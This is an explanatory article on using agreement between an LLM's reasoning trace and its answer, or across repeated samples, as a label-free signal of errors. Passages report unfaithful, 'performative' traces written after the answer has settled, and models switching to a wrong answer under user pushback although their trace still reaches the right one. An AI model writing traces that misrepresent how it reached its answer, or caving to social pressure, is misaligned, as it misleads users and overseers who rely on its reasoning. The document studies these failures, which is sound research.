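# Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer as an error signal, compared with self-consistency

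## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to agree with its answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps and then a final answer. Researchers call the text before the answer a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace normally leads to an answer of its own, and a mismatch between that answer and the one the model gave suggests an error. Researchers can check for a mismatch without knowing the correct answer. The established method that also works without the correct answer is self-consistency, in which researchers ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers match. Most experiments that compare the two methods date from 2026, and most use mathematics or factual questions that take several steps.

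Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, use the equation 3(x − 2) = 24 as an illustration. A model divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, adds 2 to both sides to get x = 10, and then returns 8. The working is correct, but the model has copied the wrong number from it. Now suppose the model expands the bracket as 3x − 2 instead of 3x − 6. It gets 3x = 26 and returns 26/3. This answer is wrong, but it agrees with the trace because every step after the expansion is correct. Comparing the trace with the answer therefore catches the copying error but not the expansion error.

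Trace-answer agreement holds when the answer implied by a model's intermediate representation matches its final answer. An intermediate representation is anything the model generates on the way to an answer that itself implies an answer. A trace is one kind, and others include answers to parts of a question and written descriptions of a scene. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps need not be prose and can instead be a program that a computer can run, visual states, or a log of tool calls that someone can replay. Some traces imply no answer, and researchers have to decide how to treat them. *CORA* (2026), which deals with models that take images as input, counts a response as inconsistent if the trace either contradicts the answer or gives no real evidence for it.

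Self-consistency was introduced as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses per question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that several different lines of reasoning can lead to a hard problem's one correct answer, while mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely to lead to the same answer as each other.

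The count also serves as a confidence score. The vote share of an answer is the fraction of samples that give it, and self-consistency's score for a question is the largest vote share among the answers. With K samples and a⁽ᵏ⁾ for the answer of sample k:

$$q_K=\max_b\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[a^{(k)}=b\right]$$

Vote share and trace-answer agreement are both error signals, which are scores computed without the correct answer and meant to separate wrong responses from right ones. If seven of ten samples return x = 10, that answer's vote share is 0.7. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audits systems that use vote share to decide which answers to trust.

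### Agreement, validity and faithfulness

Agreement doesn't guarantee that reasoning is valid or faithful, two properties that Nwadike and colleagues distinguish. Reasoning is faithful when it shows how the model got its answer, and valid when its steps are correct and support the conclusion. Valid reasoning therefore always agrees with its answer, but reasoning can agree with its answer without being valid, as the bad expansion shows. This can happen even when the answer is right, because two mistakes in a trace can cancel.

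A trace is faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. A trace can be valid and agree with the answer without being faithful. For example, a model might in effect settle on x = 10 as soon as it has processed the equation, then write out algebra that the answer doesn't depend on. Something like this seems to be common. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applies five detectors for unfaithful steps to about 168,000 places where the trace diverged from an internal measure of the model's answer. In 58% of the detections, the model was still writing steps after its answer had stabilised. Replacing the text of such steps left final accuracy essentially unchanged.

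Unfaithful traces can still give a useful error signal if they agree with right answers more often than with wrong ones, whatever causes the agreement. But if a model settles on 26/3 early and then writes steps to fit it, the trace will always agree with the answer and so provides no independent evidence that the answer is right.

### The four cases

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) sort responses by whether the answer is right and whether the trace supports it. They removed the final answer from each trace and had another model, Llama-4-Scout, choose the option that the remaining text supported or answer "inconclusive". The multiple-choice questions covered history, government and world facts. The table applies the four cases to the equation and adds their frequencies for one model, Qwen3-32B, answering in English. The frequencies follow from its accuracy of 86.98%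 and from how often its trace failed to support a right answer (1.16%) or a wrong one (8.88%).

| Answer | Trace supports it? | With 3(x − 2) = 24 | Per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Trace reaches 10, model returns 10 | 8,597 |
| Right | No | Trace reaches 26/3, model returns 10 | 101 |
| Wrong | Yes | Trace reaches 26/3, model returns 26/3 | 1,186 |
| Wrong | No | Trace reaches 10, model returns 8 | 116 |

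Of 1,302 wrong answers, 1,186 came with a trace that supported them, so most errors on these questions look like the bad expansion, and few like the copying slip. Ovalle and colleagues judged about 66,600 responses from six models in six languages. The "no" rows deserve some caution because each rests on roughly twenty actual responses, if the total divides evenly across models and languages. The judge model also agreed with the human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 test cases, so some of the recorded mismatches are probably the judge's errors.

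Errors in which the reasoning and the answer visibly disagree become much more frequent under pressure from a user. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then pushed back for eight rounds without offering new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C for a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the new trace reached C again, but the model answered D. Across a set of general-knowledge questions, the trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of the cases where this model first switched from right to wrong.

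Li and colleagues record whether the trace reaches the *correct* answer, whereas Ovalle and colleagues record whether it supports the answer the model *gave*. The two approaches are equivalent when there are only two possible answers. With four, a trace can end at A while the model returns B and the correct answer is C. Li and colleagues count that response as "both wrong", along with responses whose trace and answer share the same error, although comparing the trace with the answer would have flagged it.

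### How much agreement tells

Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if it occurs more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, it says nothing, however high they are. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. In words, it is how often trace and answer agree when the answer is right, divided by how often they agree when the answer is wrong:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

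Multiplying the prior odds that the answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after seeing agreement. Yu and colleagues tested agreement by re-elicitation, which means giving the model its own finished trace and asking for the answer again. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two answers matched for 87.6% of correct responses and 24.7% of incorrect ones, a ratio of about 3.5. If a model is right 60% of the time, its prior odds are 1.5, and agreement raises them to 5.3, a probability of 84%. The ratio for disagreement is 12.4% over 75.3%, or about 0.16, which lowers the probability of a right answer to about 20%.

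The table's figures for Qwen3-32B are different. Trace and answer agreed for 98.84% of right answers and 91.12% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08, so seeing agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 87.0% to 87.9%. Disagreement was 7.7 times as frequent with wrong answers as with right ones, which makes it strong evidence of an error, but it was rare. In Korean, the same model's traces failed to support 7.3% of right answers and 18.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.6, so disagreement was more common but weaker evidence of an error.

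These numbers show that the ratio depends on the combination of model, task and method of comparison, so a ratio measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. We can't conclude from them that re-elicitation beats a judge model, because the questions and models differ as well as the procedure. Training can also change the ratio. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that rewarding image- and video-capable models for correct answers alone made them more accurate but made their traces agree with their answers less often.

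Someone who already has the vote share needs a narrower ratio, taken among responses with the same vote share:

$$\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right},\,q_K)}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong},\,q_K)}$$

Agreement could have a good ratio overall but a ratio of 1 here if it only identified the same easy questions on which all the samples give the same answer. It might then replace self-consistency and take less compute, but it would add no information when the two are used together. Conversely, a signal that is weak on its own may catch wrong answers that every sample gives.

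### Precision, recall, abstention and AUROC

When a signal flags responses as suspect, precision is the share of flagged responses that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that the signal flags. In the table above, disagreement flags 217 responses, of which 116 are wrong, so precision is 53%, against a base error rate of 13%. Recall is 116 out of 1,302, or about 9%. Such a flag could be useful to a reviewer with time to check only a few answers, but not to a hospital that needed to catch nearly every error.

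A system can abstain, meaning that it withholds a response whose score falls below a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If Qwen3-32B had abstained whenever its reasoning and answer disagreed, coverage would have been 97.8% and selective risk 12.1%, barely below its 13.0% error rate without abstention. Agreement is a yes-or-no signal, so it allows only this one threshold. Vote share over eight samples takes several values, so an operator can choose how much coverage to give up.

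To compare signals without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. For a yes-or-no signal the formula is short:

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})\right)$$

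Qwen3-32B's figures give an AUROC of 0.54. The value is low because most pairs of a right and a wrong response are tied, with both responses agreeing with their traces. A signal can therefore have an AUROC close to chance even when more than half of the responses it flags are wrong, which is a reason to report precision and recall as well.

### Ranking across problems or within one

AUROC compares right responses with wrong ones, and the result depends heavily on whether the two responses in a pair answer the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that doesn't depend on the exact scores. A model answers an easy problem ten times and gets it right nine times, and every response scores 0.9. It answers a hard problem ten times and gets it right once, and every response scores 0.1.

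Pool the twenty responses. There are ten right and ten wrong, hence 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs the right response comes from the easy problem and the wrong one from the hard problem, and the right one scores higher.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the right response scores lower.
- In 18 pairs both responses answer the same problem and tie, which counts as nine.

The total is 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. But within each problem every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. We can use the score to tell which problem is hard, but not to choose among ten answers to it.

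Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as a weighted average, with λ for the fraction of pairs whose two responses answer the same problem:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem part is 0.5 and the between-problem part is 81/82. Any score that is the same for every response to a problem has a within-problem part of exactly 0.5. If a study collects only one response per problem, λ is zero and the pooled figure contains no within-problem information.

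This has misled people in practice. Bulut rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal activations after four tokens (words or pieces of words) of output to forecast whether the response will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than chance. On 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a crude estimate of problem difficulty that didn't use the trace had an AUROC of 0.873.

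The vote share of the most common answer is a score of this kind. It is the same for every response to a problem, so its within-problem AUROC is always 0.5. If the ten answers to the hard problem are all different, the vote share is 0.1 on that problem and 0.9 on the easy one, which reproduces the example. If the nine wrong answers to the hard problem are identical instead, the vote share is 0.9 on both problems, and the pooled AUROC drops to 0.5.

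Another version of vote share scores each response by the share of samples that match *its own* answer, so scores can vary within a problem. On the easy problem, the nine right responses score 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.1, which ranks them perfectly. On a hard problem with nine identical wrong answers, the ranking is completely reversed. Yu and colleagues computed both versions from eight samples. Across problems, the most-common-answer version did slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.878 against 0.867.

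Trace-answer agreement can also reflect how easy a problem is. Easy problems may produce both more agreement and more right answers, which alone would push the likelihood ratio above 1. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) control for this by using only problems that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They cut each trace three quarters of the way through, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over problems. For Nemotron2-9B, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%, a ratio of only 1.2. All five models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks, so difficulty cannot fully explain the link between agreement and correctness.

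### What a fair comparison needs

The choice between the two rankings should depend on the use. A system that decides which questions to answer needs a score that compares well across problems, while one that picks among several answers to the same question needs a score that works within a problem. A score that does the first well may not do the second. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each sample's vote by a confidence score and tested four kinds of score on nine models. The best-calibrated score, meaning the one closest to actual accuracy, was the model's own rating of its answer as 0 or 1. Voting with it needed 10% fewer samples than plain voting. The most useful score was the probability the model assigned to "1" when asked for the same rating, which needed 46% fewer samples even though it was less well calibrated.

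Whether responses are ranked within problems or across them can determine whether trace-answer agreement or vote share scores higher. Within a problem, the vote share of the most common answer is the same for every response, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any informative signal beats it. Across problems, vote share benefits from the information it carries about difficulty. Yu and colleagues score one response per problem and rank across problems, while Iwase and colleagues rank within them, so comparing an AUROC from one study with an AUROC from the other would be meaningless.

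A fair comparison also needs equal compute, because self-consistency improves as the number of samples grows. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) argued this for methods that try to improve a model's answers, and found plain self-consistency remarkably competitive when compute was comparable. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the same kind of comparison with confidence intervals, on small open models and two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei generated 16 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets from them to plot self-consistency's accuracy against the number of tokens it generates. Mirzaei then compared each rival method with this curve at the number of tokens the method used, including those for critique or checking. No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the rival method was reliably worse. These tests measured the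 accuracy of answers rather than the detection of errors, but compute should be counted in the same way for an error signal that needs a second trace, a program or a judge model.

How self-consistency compares with re-eliciting an answer from a finished trace can depend on whether we measure tokens or time. Eight samples take roughly eight times the tokens of one, which matters to someone who pays by the token. For someone waiting for an answer, the increase is smaller, because a computer can generate samples in parallel. In Yu and colleagues' measurements with Qwen3-8B, eight samples took only 2.39 times as long as a single response, and re-eliciting an answer took 1.02 times as long.

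Vote share doesn't need labelled examples, but the full method of Yu and colleagues does. They fit a logistic regression to responses already marked right or wrong, using agreement, the probability of the repeated answer and a profile of the model's token probabilities as inputs. Some of the method's advantage over a raw vote count could come from these labels, so they added a baseline that fits the same regression, with the same labels, to vote share and related statistics. Converting even a yes-or-no agreement signal into a probability of error requires labels, because the rates in the likelihood ratio have to be estimated from responses whose correctness is known.

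## When does agreement across samples fail to reveal an error?

Self-consistency misses an error when most of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, because the vote share is then high. Vote share is therefore a less reliable error signal when samples often agree on wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues expected samples to rarely agree on a wrong answer, since mistakes can lead to many different answers. The standard method at the time was greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable token at each step and so produces a single trace. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. In one sampled trace it computed 60 − 20 − 15, and in another it put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted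 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each trace by its probability under the model. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its traces. They found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of samples that agreed with the chosen answer, and suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence.

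### The same wrong answer every time

Counting matches is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. In free text, "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the samples into groups, with two responses in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, with p_c for the fraction of samples in group c, it is

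$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Semantic entropy measures how samples are split among different meanings, and a high value suggests an error. Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give log 10, or about 2.30. Entropy depends on the size of every group, whereas vote share depends only on the largest. If six of ten samples agree, the vote share is 0.6 regardless of the other four, but the entropy is 0.67 if those four agree with each other and 1.23 if they are all different. Like vote share, semantic entropy relies on wrong answers differing from one another.

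Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. For four models and two sets of factual questions, they built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors in each. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. Across all the models and question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

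Part of this drop occurs because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, so any score that measures disagreement has to fail on them. Its performance can even fall below 0.5, since correct answers sometimes vary a little in meaning, while these errors almost never do.

The results for other signals are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force those signals to fail. One signal is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. On the same questions and model, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The AUROC of a classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in several respects.

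Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors for Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a similar result for newer models from Zhang and others' study of financial questions. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. That study reworded each question instead of sampling repeatedly, so these errors persisted even when the input changed.

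A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added activations from a second model to their classifier, its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent SciQ errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Re-elicitation uses the same model to write and read the trace, so it gets no information from a second model, but it doesn't depend on variation between samples.

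### High agreement on hard questions

Ding measured how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer on two difficult benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three people drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in total.

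Ding compared vote share with whether the most common answer was right, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally lower on GPQA than on AIME. GPQA questions have four options, so even random guessing produces a fair amount of agreement.

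The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's average vote share was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller model. GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

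That 48% comes from prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate above the same threshold was 39% with such prompts and 28% with prompts that did ask for it. Ding didn't test GPT-4.1 with step-by-step prompts, so the 48% may overstate the problem for self-consistency as Wang and colleagues used it.

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 questions, shuffled the options twice, and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 46% and 39%. With so few questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions, and both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.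 When every sample sees the options in the same order, a preference for a position biases all the samples in the same direction and raises the vote share.

Agreement between models from different companies can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the GPQA questions Ding compared, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them (67%). Chance would produce about 31% matches, given how often each model picked each letter. The 67% is not directly comparable to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues looked at all of one model's self-consistent errors on questions with free-text answers. A few GPQA questions may also have faulty answer keys, which would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

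The data have other weaknesses. The samples came from students in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and could have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, at equal accuracy. The main study included no models trained to reason at length before answering, which are now the usual choice for problems of this kind.

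### Switching reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the model's weights. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually differ in training data, size and much else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on five benchmarks with 1,171 problems in total, taking eight samples per problem. Adding four other models for a broader comparison brought the total to 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

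Althoubi measured how concentrated the wrong answers to a problem are with a collision index. It is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong. If four of the wrong samples give one answer and the fifth gives another, C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and the wrong answer wins the vote by four to three. If two of the wrong samples match and the other three all give different answers, C = (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the right answer wins by three to two. Accuracy per sample is the same in both cases, so only the concentration of errors changes the result.

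The table gives Althoubi's results for Qwen3. The last two columns show the percentage of problems in what Althoubi calls the danger zone, where fewer than half of the samples were right. AMC is another American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options.

| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off |
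|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
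| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024, but they aren't fully independent because they involve only two models. Four differences have confidence intervals that include zero, so the main evidence for an effect is the consistent direction.

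Another explanation is that a model with reasoning on fails only on harder problems, where mistakes might be more uniform. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median increase fell only from 0.133 to 0.124, so the choice of problems explains little of the effect.

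A preference for certain option positions is also an unlikely cause, since the options and their order were the same in both modes. Reasoning could still change how strongly a model favours a position, and Althoubi didn't shuffle the options to test this. But the effect also appears on the mathematics benchmarks, which have no options.

Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning works against this by making the model right more often, which leaves fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers matters. If at least five of eight samples are right, the right answer wins however the others are distributed. On average, the danger zone contained 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on.

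The two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed 25% of the errors for both the four reasoning models in the study and the four others. The reasoning models gained less in accuracy, 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they were already right about 96% of the time. Within the danger zone, when at least one sample was right, the vote chose the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. We would expect a difference in this direction if reasoning models' errors were more concentrated, but there were too few such problems to establish it.

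The cancellation was less complete for error detection. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. Vote share was a somewhat worse error signal when the same model reasoned, although this held on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately. The pattern also didn't appear in the comparison between different models, where vote share worked very slightly better for the reasoning models.

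### Weighting the votes by confidence

Giving more weight to samples that seem more reliable may not improve on a plain vote. Althoubi tested seven weighting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks. Six schemes used a single signal, such as trace length or token probability, and one combined the signals. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

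The weighting schemes could do little to improve accuracy because they rarely changed the winning answer. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues got a better result from weighting, but they measured how many samples it saved, whereas Althoubi fixed the number at eight and measured accuracy. Althoubi also didn't test discarding low-confidence samples before the vote.

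Some confidence signals mean different things in different settings. In the scheme that combined six signals, a high probability for the answer's own tokens counted in favour of the answer when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Bahuguna's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that still writes out its steps, suggest why this probability is a poor guide to correctness. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the answer's median advantage over the next option was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. The model gave nearly all the probability to whatever answer its trace had led to. Within a question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference in this advantage between right and wrong samples.

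### How much of a wrong consensus is mechanical?

Even independent votes produce some agreement, because the winner is by definition the answer with the most votes. Strong agreement on a wrong answer might also mean that something links the samples' errors. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement independent votes would produce. From Ding's GPT-4.1 data, they selected the batches of 50 samples in which a wrong answer had won, and compared the winner's vote share with simulations of independent votes.

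In the first simulation, each vote had the same chance of being right as the model had on that question, and wrong votes were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues kept only the simulated batches in which a wrong answer won. These batches reproduced 34% to 55% of the observed agreement, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

The second simulation kept the votes independent but gave each question its own favoured wrong answers, estimated from other batches of samples for the same question. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the reported figures imply that a winning wrong answer held about 87% of the votes on average. That share would be about 38% if errors were spread evenly, and about 79% with favoured wrong answers.

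On GPQA, then, at most a small gap remains for correlated errors between samples to explain. The gap on AIME is larger, at 22% to 41%, but the way the students collected the data may account for it. Samples in one batch shared a prompt, while other batches for the same question often used another student's prompt. If the prompt affects which wrong answer the model is most likely to give, samples within a batch will agree more than one would predict from the other batches. When Zhang and colleagues let the favoured answers vary between batches, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than they had observed. They also compared pairs of batches from GPT-4.1-mini and found different winning answers on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when nearly all the samples in one GPQA batch agreed, the other batch had a different winning answer 17% of the time.

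Zhang and colleagues then used a fixed procedure to sample five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The second simulation reproduced all of the agreement for every model on both benchmarks. We can't tell whether the difference from GPT-4.1 comes from the models or from the more uniform procedure, because both changed.

If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, independent samples will keep producing it, and taking more of them makes it more certain to win the vote. The simulations don't show why that answer is the most likely one. A common misconception in the training data or a badly worded question could produce the same pattern.

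### When voting lowers accuracy

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. A vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. On a second question, the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. Voting over 64 samples raises accuracy on this question from 40% to about 95%. Average accuracy across the two questions rises from 35% to 49%, even though voting lowers accuracy on the first.

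Bahuguna found this combination on GPQA Diamond with two small models, taking 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, because the questions that benefited gained more than the others lost. The title's claim that self-consistency backfires is therefore true of most questions but not of the total score. The Qwen2.5-7B results are better evidence because Llama-3-8B's accuracy before voting was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

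To test whether agreement could help a system avoid harmful votes, Bahuguna used a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2% for Llama-3-8B, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64, and other thresholds did no better. Choosing the best sample size for each question would have scored 48.6% and 44.0%, although those ceilings are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna chose and scored the sizes on the same data.

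When at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right only 28.6% of the time at that level of agreement, slightly below the 30.4% it achieved when fewer than half agreed, though only 35 questions were in the high-agreement group. Bahuguna does not identify the cause. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates errors, but neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode, so this can't be the whole explanation.

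### What self-consistency still does well

Voting rarely introduces errors on problems that a model mostly gets right. Althoubi found that it did so in at most 0.2% of cases for every model and benchmark. Voting also needs few samples, as Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first five or ten.

Agreement is also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus, and it used 60% fewer samples on average with the same error rate. Bahuguna's rule kept nearly all the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with 63% of the samples for one model and 71% for the other. Stopping at a wrong consensus does no extra harm, because further sampling would probably have returned the same wrong answer. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well in Ding's data. It reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using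 GPT-4.1-mini on every question, because the larger model wasn't more accurate.

Vote share also ranks questions fairly well. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the GPT-4.1 data, the 20% of batches with the highest agreement had a right answer 42% to 83% of the time, which is 1.2 to 3.6 times the accuracy of a single sample. Althoubi's AUROCs for Qwen3 range from 0.81 to 0.96, which is high for a signal that requires no labels.

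Multiple-choice benchmarks make vote share look worse than it is, because some right answers are lucky guesses that no signal could separate from unlucky ones. Althoubi derives the best possible AUROC for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the ceiling is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

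The first term is the share of right answers that the model gave without guessing, which a perfect signal would rank above every error. The second is the share it guessed, which can only rank at chance. Google's Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA, so by this formula it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, and guessed 53% of the answers it got right. Its agreement AUROC of 0.605 is low compared with 1, but less so compared with the ceiling of 0.735. The same limit applies to trace-answer agreement or any other score computed from the model's own output, as long as the model picks at random on questions it can't answer.

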